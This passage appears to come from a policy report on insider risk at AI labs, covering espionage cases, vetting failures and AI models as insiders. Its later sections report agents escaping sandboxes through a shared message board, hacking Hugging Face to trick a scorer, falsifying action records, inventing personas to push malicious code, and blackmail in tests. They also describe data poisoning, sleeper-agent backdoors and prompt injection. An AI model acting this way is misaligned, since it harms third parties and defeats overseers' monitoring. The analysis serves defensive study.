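Prosecutors alleged a Saudi connection a few days later, in a memo asking the court to keep Alfozan in jail. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that he had often exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a new AI initiative in the kingdom. Prosecutors say he agreed that Saudi Arabia needed him more than America did, but said he would not leave OpenAI until his shares vested. They also found a note headed "Riyadh tasks" and a one-way ticket for 12 October. His wife and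 baby left the day after his arrest, on tickets that a Saudi military official had allegedly bought.

UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, citing Fortune, adds that he allegedly opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs" and used an internal tool to ask about OpenAI's meetings with a Saudi ministry and Humain, the state AI company. Investigators also found photographs of another recorder and of televisions in other OpenAI rooms.

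Much of this fits an innocent explanation as well as a sinister one. A Saudi engineer might consider a job at home, and the trip was for parental leave. His lawyers said he had lived in the United States for 15 years and had an interview for American citizenship on 6 November. The Saudi consulate offered to pay his bail and refuse him travel documents. Prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. Judge Alex Tse kept him in custody on 19 October as a flight risk.

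By late November the case for foreign espionage had weakened. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) quotes Tse, via the New York Times, as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

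Prosecutors are still pursuing the matter. At the same hearing, they said they had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices and that dozens captured OpenAI meetings. They also said they found trade-secret material on his computer, though an engineer may have such material for his work. In an earlier filing, they objected that the defence seemed to assume the investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, but his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

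OpenAI said it had no sign of improper access to weights, source code or customer data, which is reassuring about its files but doesn't rule out recorded conversations. According to the complaint, executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, technical progress and dealings with the government, and ABC News reports that they also briefed government officials there. If the allegations are true, the person with the recorder could have learned algorithmic secrets and official plans without touching a protected server. A state-run lab would probably hold such meetings in a room where electronics are banned, and a company could easily do the same.

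Saudi Arabia's history with another American technology company gave investigators a reason to look for a Saudi link, but it is not evidence against Alfozan. The Independent's *Arrest of Saudi for lying to FBI shows kingdom’s reach in US* recounts that prosecutors alleged in 2019 that the kingdom had recruited two Twitter employees to spy on users, including Saudi dissidents. One, Ali Alzabarah, left the country before the government could charge him. A jury found the other, Ahmad Abouammo, guilty in 2022, and he has since gone to the US Supreme Court (2025) over where he should have stood trial.

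### The Google trade-secrets case

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen with permanent residence in the United States, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the indictment cited in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described the chips and software of the supercomputers Google uses to train its AI models. He allegedly pasted the material into a note-taking program on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which hid the copying from Google's monitoring.

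Meanwhile the Chinese start-up Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he also applied to a talent programme backed by the Chinese government. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his badge so that he appeared to be at work. Google noticed nothing for about 18 months after the first upload.

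In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the defendant intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved either (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He had earlier written that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Prosecutors had wanted nearly six years (Atkins, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*, 2026).

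A court has found Ding guilty of theft, while Alfozan is still presumed innocent. In both cases, investigators looked for a foreign government's involvement and either found mostly personal ambition or could not tell the two apart. Whether a government was involved may matter little to the company, since a start-up in China can use stolen designs regardless of who told the thief to take them, but it matters a great deal in court. If Ding's files had been classified defence information, prosecutors could have used the Espionage Act, under which it can be a crime to pass such material to an unauthorised person even if no foreign government benefits. State control might deter people like Ding by making prosecution easier and sentences longer. It would probably do less to deter someone who acts from conviction or plans to leave the country before anyone notices.

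### What clearances have missed

Under state control, a much larger share of AI staff would need clearances. The US government has relied on vetting to protect its most valuable secrets since the Manhattan Project, and the failures of vetting are well documented.

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled to Britain in 1933 and began passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941. Britain's security service had reports of his politics but cleared him, partly because the British bomb project needed him. American officials accepted Britain's assurance about him when he joined their project. He gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb in 1949 closely copied the American design. Theodore Hall was a different kind of risk, an American prodigy who arrived at Los Alamos at 18 and volunteered to help the Soviets in 1944 because he thought an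 American nuclear monopoly would be dangerous. The FBI identified him years later from decoded Soviet messages, but the government never charged him, partly because it did not want to reveal in court that it could read them.

Both cases have close parallels in AI. A government in a race with China would be tempted, as Britain was, to overlook warning signs about a brilliant researcher. It might also admit allied scientists based on another country's assurances. Some AI researchers fear what would happen if only one country had superintelligence, much as Hall feared an American monopoly.

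Later cases include career officials, a contractor and a junior technician.

| Person | Position | Main apparent motive | Time from first known offence to identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist, British and American bomb projects | Communism | About 8 years |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist, Los Alamos | Fear of an American nuclear monopoly | About 5 years |
| Robert Hanssen | FBI counterintelligence agent | Money and a wish to outwit colleagues | About 21 years, with breaks |
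| Ana Montes | Cuba analyst, Defense Intelligence Agency | Opposition to American policy in Latin America | About 16 years |
| Edward Snowden | NSA contractor | Objection to mass surveillance | About a year; he named himself |
| Jack Teixeira | Computer technician, Air National Guard | Showing off to online friends | Over a year |

Hanssen sold secrets to Moscow while working in counterintelligence at the FBI, which never gave him a lie-detector test. Montes passed one in 1994, although Cuba had recruited her before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency. She mostly memorised documents at her desk and typed them up at home, so file-transfer logs would not have exposed her method. The same method would work well for stealing algorithmic secrets.

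Snowden and Teixeira worked in technical support, where people can often access far more information than their jobs require. By October 2021 the Pentagon had enrolled its cleared workforce in continuous vetting, which automatically checks criminal, financial and other records between reviews that used to be years apart. Teixeira began posting secrets to the chat service Discord a few months later. Continuous vetting did not stop him, and the Air Force's inspector general found that some people in his unit had seen him looking at intelligence he did not need and deliberately failed to report all they knew.

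Investigators stopped many of the spies in the PERSEREC data at their first attempt, often because the person had offered secrets to an undercover FBI agent, while a smaller group continued for years. Nobody knows how many spies were never found, and it is equally hard to count the people whom vetting turned away or who never applied because they knew they would fail. The famous cases show that a clearance cannot guarantee loyalty, but they are not evidence that a lab without clearances would be safer.

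Vetting also rarely exposed the long-serving spies. Decoded messages led to Fuchs and Hall, a paid Russian source supplied the file that identified Hanssen, and other intelligence helped to confirm a colleague's suspicion of Montes. A company can interview its staff repeatedly, but it has no agents in Moscow or Beijing who might tell it that an employee is a spy. A government's intelligence sources may therefore offer more protection against a disciplined spy than its vetting does.

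### The stolen vetting files

To judge whether a person is vulnerable to pressure, investigators have to record how someone could pressure them. The standard American questionnaire asks about relatives, foreign contacts, debts, arrests, drug use and, in some circumstances, mental health. In 2014 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then managed most government background checks, held millions of these forms.

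In March 2014, OPM found an intruder in its network and watched him until it was ready to shut him out in May. It did not notice that other hackers had got in earlier that month with a contractor's login. That summer they copied the background files, and in 2015 they took fingerprints. OPM discovered the breach in April 2015. It eventually reported that the hackers had stolen 5.6 million sets of fingerprints and the records of 21.5 million people. Of those people, 1.8 million had never applied for a clearance and were mostly applicants' spouses or partners. American officials blamed China, which denied responsibility and attributed the theft to criminals.

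A foreign service could use the stolen OPM files to find a cleared official with large debts or a brother in Shanghai. It could also look for American diplomats with no OPM file, who might be intelligence officers, since the CIA kept its own personnel records elsewhere. The Washington Post reported that the CIA withdrew officers from Beijing as a precaution. Unlike passwords, the personal histories, family ties and fingerprints in the files cannot be changed after a breach. The government has not publicly tied any particular recruitment to the theft.

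Files on staff cleared for a national AI project would be a new target for spies, and a much more concentrated one than the OPM records. Those records covered everyone from generals to former postal contractors, so a spy had to search them for useful people. The AI project's list would contain perhaps a few thousand names, nearly all worth approaching. If it also recorded each person's compartment, it would show who worked on training methods and who had access to the weights. Thieves could use AI to match the list with social media, travel records and leaked financial data within hours.

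A private lab's personnel files are valuable too, but contain far less about an employee's private life. The state could limit the damage from a breach by storing AI staff's clearance files apart from other clearance records, splitting them up, and deleting details that investigators no longer need. Hackers reportedly gained access to FBI systems in December 2026, which is a reason to take these precautions before collecting the files.

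### How numbers change the risk

Even a very loyal workforce can contain a spy if it is large enough. The formula for the chance of at least one theft among several companies, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also applies to people, where p is each person's yearly chance of betraying the secret and n is the number of people with access. If p is 1 in 10,000 and people decide independently, the chance of at least one betrayal in a year is about 10% among 1,000 people and 63% among 10,000. Over five years, the chance among 1,000 people is about 39%.

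Nobody knows the right value of p for an AI lab, but there are two very different historical reference points. PERSEREC's 209 cases average about three a year in a country where millions of people hold clearances, so the known rate is somewhere near 1 in a million a year. At Los Alamos, at least four people passed secrets to the Soviet Union: Fuchs, Hall, the machinist David Greenglass and the engineer Oscar Seborer, whom historians identified only in 2019. For several thousand staff over roughly two years, that is very roughly 1 in 3,000 a year.

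| People with access | Yearly chance of 1 in 1,000,000 each | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 28% |
| 3,000 | 0.3% | 26% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% | 96% |

The risk that a foreign service will recruit someone at a frontier lab is probably higher than for clearance holders in general and lower than it was at Los Alamos. Most clearance holders never see anything that a foreign service would take great risks to get. Los Alamos was among the most valuable targets in the world, at a time when many educated people sympathised with the Soviet Union. A declared national AI project could bring the risk closer to that of Los Alamos, because rivals would try harder to recruit its staff.

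State control would also tend to raise n, the number of people with access. A company can restrict its weights to a small team, but a government that used the same model across several agencies would add officials, military users and contractors who maintain the machines. Any of them might be easier to recruit than a well-paid researcher. If the number of people with access rose from 1,000 to 5,000, vetting and monitoring would have to cut the average person's chance of betrayal by 80% to keep the overall risk the same. That would be hard to achieve, since many determined spies have passed vetting.

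The formula treats everyone as equally dangerous, so it exaggerates the effect of adding ordinary users. A soldier who can only query a model can leak answers and perhaps a jailbreak, but not the weights. Need-to-know rules reduce n for each secret even when the workforce grows, so a state lab with 10,000 employees could still limit access to the weights to 50 people. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because an unpopular takeover or a war could change many people's loyalties at once, and one spy may recruit friends or relatives, as Julius Rosenberg recruited his brother-in-law, Greenglass.

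### Foreign-born researchers

Clearance rules would affect AI labs more than most employers, because so many of their researchers come from abroad. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top fifth of researchers working in the United States, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in America. Where someone took a first degree is an imperfect guide to citizenship, and some of these people have since become US citizens. But the United States grants clearances only to citizens, with rare and limited exceptions, so a classified national project could be unable to hire a large part of its potential staff.

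There is a real security case for some exclusion. A foreign government has more power over someone whose parents live under its rule, and that person can more easily move out of reach of American courts. Herbig found that naturalised citizens and people with foreign ties made up a larger share of known spies after 1990. A citizenship rule would have kept Ding and Alfozan, both permanent residents, out of a classified lab, but not Hall, Hanssen, Montes, Snowden or Teixeira.

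Suppose, for illustration, that a lab has 600 native-born and 400 foreign-born staff, and that the yearly chance of betrayal is 1 in 10,000 for each native-born employee and three times as high for each foreign-born one. The chance of at least one betrayal in a year is then about 16%. If the lab replaced all 400 foreign-born employees with native-born ones, the chance would fall to about 10%. That is a real improvement, but the lab would have dismissed 400 people to prevent, on average, fewer than one betrayal in ten years. It might not find 400 equally good replacements, and some of those dismissed would go to work for rivals.

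Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his American security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. Officials never proved that he had spied, but the government held him under partial house arrest for five years. It then let him go to China, where he led the country's missile programme. His departure gave China far more than anything he might have leaked by staying in California.

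The Justice Department's China Initiative, started in 2018 to fight economic espionage, led to a more recent dispute about profiling. Several prosecutions of academics collapsed, including that of Gang Chen, an MIT engineer whom the department had accused of hiding links to China. The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022 but said it would pursue such espionage in other ways, according to The Wire China. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), a survey by Yu Xie and colleagues of about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent, found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People who had reason to fear an investigation may have been more likely to answer, but it would be a serious loss if even a much smaller share left.

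Profiling can also weaken security directly. A Chinese-born researcher whom a foreign official has threatened can be a valuable source for counterintelligence officers, but only if she trusts them enough to report the threat. Security staff who concentrate on one nationality also have less time for everyone else. The Alfozan case is another reason for caution, because senior officials spoke of foreign threats and counterintelligence when they announced his arrest, but about five weeks later prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence of espionage.

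A government could manage more of the risk person by person. It could judge the strength of someone's foreign ties, offer a faster route to citizenship, and let researchers without clearances do unclassified work away from the model weights. This would be slower and more expensive than a ban, and investigators would still make mistakes. It would also be hard to do well quickly, because top-secret clearances often take many months even for native-born Americans.

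### Chinese limits on travel

China worries about losing AI staff as well as secrets, and reportedly restricts their travel. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, because they feared that travellers might reveal confidential information or that Washington might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The following month The Information reported that DeepSeek had barred some employees from travelling abroad freely, and that its parent company was holding their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither shows how widely such limits apply. DeepSeek is a private company, so AI staff can face these limits without state ownership.

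American rules are milder. Since 2017, cleared staff have generally had to report private foreign trips in advance and get approval, and they may lose their clearance if they don't. An American employer would have little legal basis for keeping an employee's passport. A national project in the United States would probably extend the reporting duty to many AI researchers who can now travel as they like.

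Travel limits make it harder for foreign intelligence officers to recruit researchers, because officers prefer to meet a source abroad, where the source's home security service isn't watching. They also keep people from taking a job with a rival. But a researcher who can't attend conferences learns less from others, and one whose employer keeps her passport has a new grievance. China can rely mainly on home-grown staff who have few easy ways to leave. American labs, however, recruit worldwide, and many of the people they want could work in London, Toronto or Beijing instead.

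## AI models as insiders

A government that cannot grant security clearances to enough researchers could give more of their work to AI models, which have no foreign relatives or travel to vet. But an agency that lets a model read secret documents or change code has added another insider to its network. The model could do harm because it makes a mistake, because its training gave it aims that nobody intended, or because a foreign intelligence service has tampered with it.

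### Why the usual definition fits a model

CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider threat as the danger that someone will do harm through "his or her authorized access", whether knowingly or not. The definition covers harm done through that access regardless of motive.

A model on a classified network has authorised access because an administrator has given it permission to open certain files and use certain tools. The harm it could do depends on those permissions. A model that only answers questions might reveal details from one compartment to a user cleared for another, or leave a crucial warning out of a summary. An agent that can also send messages, run commands and edit software might delete records or weaken a security measure.

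The words "his or her" show that the drafters had people in mind. In a June 2026 memorandum, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues argue that this is now a serious gap and that the American government should treat models in sensitive roles as insiders. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group.

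The case for treating AI models as insiders starts with the access they already have, including to the Pentagon's networks for secret and more sensitive material. Official definitions also count an insider's special understanding of an organisation as a form of access. A model that scans military networks for flaws gains such an understanding, because its results show where those networks are weak.

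The memorandum then matches behaviours that researchers have seen in models with categories from the insider rules.

| Behaviour of the model | What it could amount to on a government network |
|---|---|
| Secretly reporting information without telling the developer or user ("whistleblowing") | A leak, meaning deliberate disclosure |
| Blackmailing developers or users | Unauthorised disclosure, specifically a leak |
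| Tampering with a task or system | Sabotage or another cyber threat |
| Copying its own weights elsewhere | Unauthorised disclosure, a cyber threat or theft of government property |
| Ordinary mistakes | A spill, meaning accidental disclosure, or careless handling of secrets |

Other behaviours could make any of these worse. In some tests, models have covertly gained access to restricted tools, given false accounts of their actions or tried to disable the system monitoring them.

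Most of this evidence comes from artificial situations. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes how Anthropic put 16 models from several developers into simulated workplaces and gave each one a goal, some pressure and a way to act. Most resorted to blackmail at least sometimes, and in other set-ups models leaked confidential information. According to Lawfare, a classified model probably won't blackmail an official, and the greater concern is that intelligence agencies trust AI to help interpret information, where a distortion could be hard to notice. Pistillo and colleagues also acknowledge that misbehaviour in an adversarial test does not necessarily carry over to real use.

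### The gap in the rules and the proposed repairs

Most of the American insider rules that Pistillo and colleagues reviewed refer to "a person" or define an insider as "personnel". An office that must watch cleared staff for warning signs may therefore have no duty to watch a model with the same access. Agencies already apply computer-security rules to all their software, including limits on permissions and records of activity. The memorandum therefore goes too far when it suggests that models could be a greater risk than people because working programmes exist only for people. But the computer-security rules are mostly designed for software that does what its programmers wrote, and an AI agent chooses its own steps.

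Official guidance has started to change. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that CISA published a revised guide with new material on AI on 9 September 2026. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that this was the first revision since 2020 and that it covers AI agents and the digital identities that machines use to log in. The guide is advice for any organisation, so it does not change the binding rules for classified networks.

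Pistillo and colleagues propose three measures adapted from the treatment of human staff. Agencies should first test each model adversarially in the role and environment where it will work. Once it is in use, they should monitor it continuously to report and block harmful actions promptly. They should add controls that prevent damage even if a model gets past both the tests and the monitoring. The memorandum also calls for a list of behaviours that would disqualify a model from access, much as employees lose their clearances for certain conduct, and a procedure for withdrawing a model's permissions.

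An earlier summary, Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), describes how the testing might work. The Pentagon would start in controlled, low-stakes settings and move on to data similar to what the model would handle in service. Officials would set acceptable failure rates before testing and compare the results with those rates before deciding whether to deploy the model. Setting the rates in advance would make it harder to excuse a bad result once a programme had momentum. Apollo Research has a professional interest in the proposal because it does this kind of testing, but the reasoning does not depend on who runs the tests.

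### Where the comparison with people fails

Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human insiders. This is a fair description of the harm, since a leaked file does the same damage whoever sent it, but a poor guide to preventing it. Some familiar safeguards are useless against models, while models allow other safeguards that employers could not apply to people.

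Unlike human employees, many copies of the same AI model can share a single flaw. If an agency has 1,000 employees, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of betraying a secret in a given year, there is about a 10% chance of a betrayal that year, most likely by only one employee. If the agency instead runs 1,000 copies of a model, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that a hidden flaw makes every copy misbehave that year, the chance of any betrayal is only 0.01%, but all 1,000 copies would fail together. The average number of betrayals is 0.1 in both cases. Real copies would fall somewhere between independent and simultaneous failure, because they work on different documents and their outputs vary at random.

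AI agents also work faster than the people who supervise them. A human spy may take months to copy an archive by hand, which gives colleagues time to become suspicious. An AI agent with the right permissions could copy the same archive before a security officer reads the first alert.

To predict what a model will do, an agency has to study its training and the task it has been given, since harmful behaviour is more likely to come from those. The usual motives for spying don't help, because a model has no debts for an investigator to find and no parents whom a foreign official can threaten. Continuous vetting would also have no records to check.

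A foreign intelligence service might be able to direct a model without recruiting it, by using prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, and the model may follow them as though they came from its user. Intelligence agencies are unusually exposed to this because their adversaries wrote much of what they collect. A foreign ministry that suspected the NSA of reading its messages could put instructions in them for the NSA's models. There is no public evidence that this has happened. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), which applies the methods of personnel security to AI, warns that outside attackers can subvert AI insiders as well as human ones.

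The law cannot deter a model either, because a model cannot be sent to prison and the Espionage Act applies to people. Prosecutors could look for a person who was reckless or had criminal intent, but there may be no such person if the developer, administrator and user all followed the rules.

In other respects an agency has far more power over a model than over an employee. It can test the model in the same situation thousands of times, record every action, and restore an earlier version if something goes wrong. Investigators can also read the reasoning that many models write out as they work. Need-to-know is easier to enforce too because, unlike an employee, a copy that has worked on one compartment retains nothing for its next task unless someone has given it a memory or trained it on the material.

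*We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary by Martin and Mercer for the British defence institute RUSI, predicted that AI insiders would be harder to find than human ones because they would learn better ways to avoid detection. The incidents of 2026 give this prediction mixed support. Investigators reconstructed the agents' actions in more detail than they could expect with a human spy, but in several cases nobody noticed what the agents had done until days or months afterwards.

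### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest known incident began inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The company was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran as agents with reduced safeguards, on isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. The main model was an internal research system that the company did not plan to release.

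Agents that were stuck on their tasks found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared internal service, and then used that service to reach the internet. From there, without any human telling them to, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack. In their written reasoning, the agents most often said they wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Some agents experimented with falsifying the records of their actions,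 though the investigators rarely found signs that the agents wanted to deceive people.

Most of the agents had nothing to gain by cheating. They already had the correct answer to their task but believed the scorer would reject it, because they had read about a check that OpenAI's version did not contain.

OpenAI missed chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using an earlier message board, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know what that activity meant. The company rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July, when agents already had administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters.

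OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on the company's public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. The outside investigators could not check this claim. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited their review to the week of 7 to 13 July, and Greenblatt lists safeguard effectiveness among the subjects the review did not cover.

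### Anthropic's and Britain's test runs

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic looked for similar cases in 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, the earliest in April, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic was able to contact had not noticed the access.

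The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise that involves breaking into a fictional network to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told them in its instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment.

The three models responded differently to signs that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company in four runs, and each time it recognised that the system was real and carried on. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. Early in its reasoning, it noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but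 stopped when it found evidence that the company was real.

Anthropic sees a possible improvement from older to newer models but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. It also considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models pursued their assigned task under a false belief. That is a reasonable reading of most of the runs, but it fits the Opus 4.7 runs less well, because that model kept attacking after identifying the target as real in its reasoning.

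Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the 19 unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a single exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times in total, using seven models on two simulated networks. They had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The actions occurred in 10 runs, one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%) and nine of the 43 with Mythos 5 (about 21%).

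In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the runs within an hour.

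The 21% figure does not measure how often Mythos 5 misbehaves in general. In some runs, a configuration error made the task look impossible to solve legitimately. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. OpenAI adds that the instructions named several systems as out of bounds but did not explain how agents were allowed to use the open internet. However, some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

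### What the incidents can show about classified use

The incidents show that current models can keep up harmful, unauthorised activity for days without direction from a foreign service. They are much weaker evidence of how often this would happen on a classified network. The models in these tests were told to hack something and lacked some or all of their usual safeguards, and many of the tasks were extremely hard. An analyst who asks a model to summarise intercepted messages is using it under very different conditions.

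The closest government equivalent is the work of agencies such as the NSA, which has used Mythos to look for weaknesses in military and foreign networks. This work also involves giving a model a hacking task, and it may require weaker safeguards. A model that misunderstood the limits of its task could attack the wrong country's systems, with more serious consequences than a breach at a software company.

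Whether a model thinks it is being tested could affect how safely it behaves. The Claude models did damage partly because they mistook real systems for an exercise, and a model on a military network might make the same error. A model might also recognise an official test and behave better in it than it would in service.

A clean test record is limited evidence of reliability too. If a model passes all of 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. An agency that gave it 100,000 similar tasks a day might then see up to 300 failures a day. OpenAI likewise cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

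OpenAI describes its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But AISI found in September that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported that Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, with OpenAI's cyber filters off. Both claims could be right, because a model can behave better across ordinary work and worse in one demanding kind of task.

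### Agents on government networks today

A disputed case suggests how an agent could get into a government system without any official decision. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* relays a WIRED investigation published on 29 October 2026. A contractor allegedly connected a personal AI coding agent to a Pentagon environment that several intelligence agencies use. The agent reportedly ran there for about two months with administrator access and appears to have sent passwords and a network map to an outside website.

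Accenture said an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit, but did not say whether it denied that the connection took place. The network was unclassified, and there is no public evidence that a foreign service obtained the material. If the account is accurate, the agent needed no clearance of its own because it used the contractor's.

Other organisations might not notice such an agent. The Pentagon's vetting agency found that 44% of the organisations it surveyed had little or no view of what their AI agents were doing, according to FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*. In MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn*, Nitin Pillai of the security company Appgate says that AI agents often lack their own identities and that agencies can't quickly disable one that goes wrong. Appgate gains from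 this warning because it is developing a product to disable such agents quickly. His advice to give each agent its own identity is still sensible, because otherwise a log cannot show whether a person or a program opened a file.

### Tampering by a foreign service

A foreign service could also try to corrupt a model before the government uses it. The training data is the easiest part to tamper with, because developers collect huge amounts of text from the public internet. An attacker could publish documents that link a rare phrase to unwanted behaviour. If the developer collects them, the model may learn the link. The attacker could then trigger the behaviour by putting the phrase in text the model will process, such as an email that an analyst asks it to translate.

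*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025 by Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, gives evidence that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the model. Many researchers had long assumed that the attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models very hard to poison. Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random text. A successful attack made the model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the phrase.

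The attack did not work reliably with 100 documents, but it did with 250 for every size of model, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training data. An intelligence service could easily write 250 web pages, whereas an attack that required 0.1% of the data would have needed roughly 155,000 documents.

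The experiment has important limits. Gibberish is easy to notice, while a spy would want something subtle, such as a hidden flaw in the code a model writes. Frontier models are far larger than 13 billion parameters, and nobody has shown publicly that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant at that scale. The attacker must also get the documents past the developer's filters, and later training may weaken the effect. In a smaller set of experiments, the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data so that a trigger made models comply with harmful requests, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. This matters for agencies that fine-tune models on collected documents, some of which an adversary may have written.

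Ordinary safety training may not remove a backdoor once it is in place. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted weaknesses when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived several kinds of safety training. When the researchers searched for bad behaviour and trained against it, some models learned to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

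Detection has made some progress since then. Later in 2024, Anthropic showed that simple measurements of the activity inside those models could predict with high accuracy when they were about to misbehave. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner for open-weight models that works without prior knowledge of the trigger. It relies on a poisoned model's tendency to memorise its poisoned examples and on the unusual pattern that a trigger leaves in the model's internal processing. It works best when the trigger always produces much the same output. Researchers have tested these methods mainly on backdoors they planted themselves, and a capable intelligence service would presumably test its own backdoors against any published scanner.

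Someone who can write to a model's weights can change its behavior without poisoning any training data. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited an open model so that it gave a false answer about the first man on the moon but otherwise performed almost normally. The company then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name nearly identical to the original developer's. If a developer records a digital fingerprint of the weights, it can detect any later change, but not one that a spy made earlier, for example through the training code.

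Attackers can also get in through suppliers. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds network software. About 18,000 customers had installed the updates, and the hackers broke into at least nine federal agencies. In 2024 an engineer found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free tool in many Linux systems. Someone using a false name had planted it after spending about two years winning the maintainer's trust. AI developers depend on a lot of such software, and on outside data firms, cloud companies and test providers. The agent in AISI's exercise tried a cruder version of the XZ method in a matter of days.

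There is no confirmed public case of a foreign service planting a backdoor in a frontier model. This is only weak evidence that none exist, because a good backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger.

### How state control would change these risks

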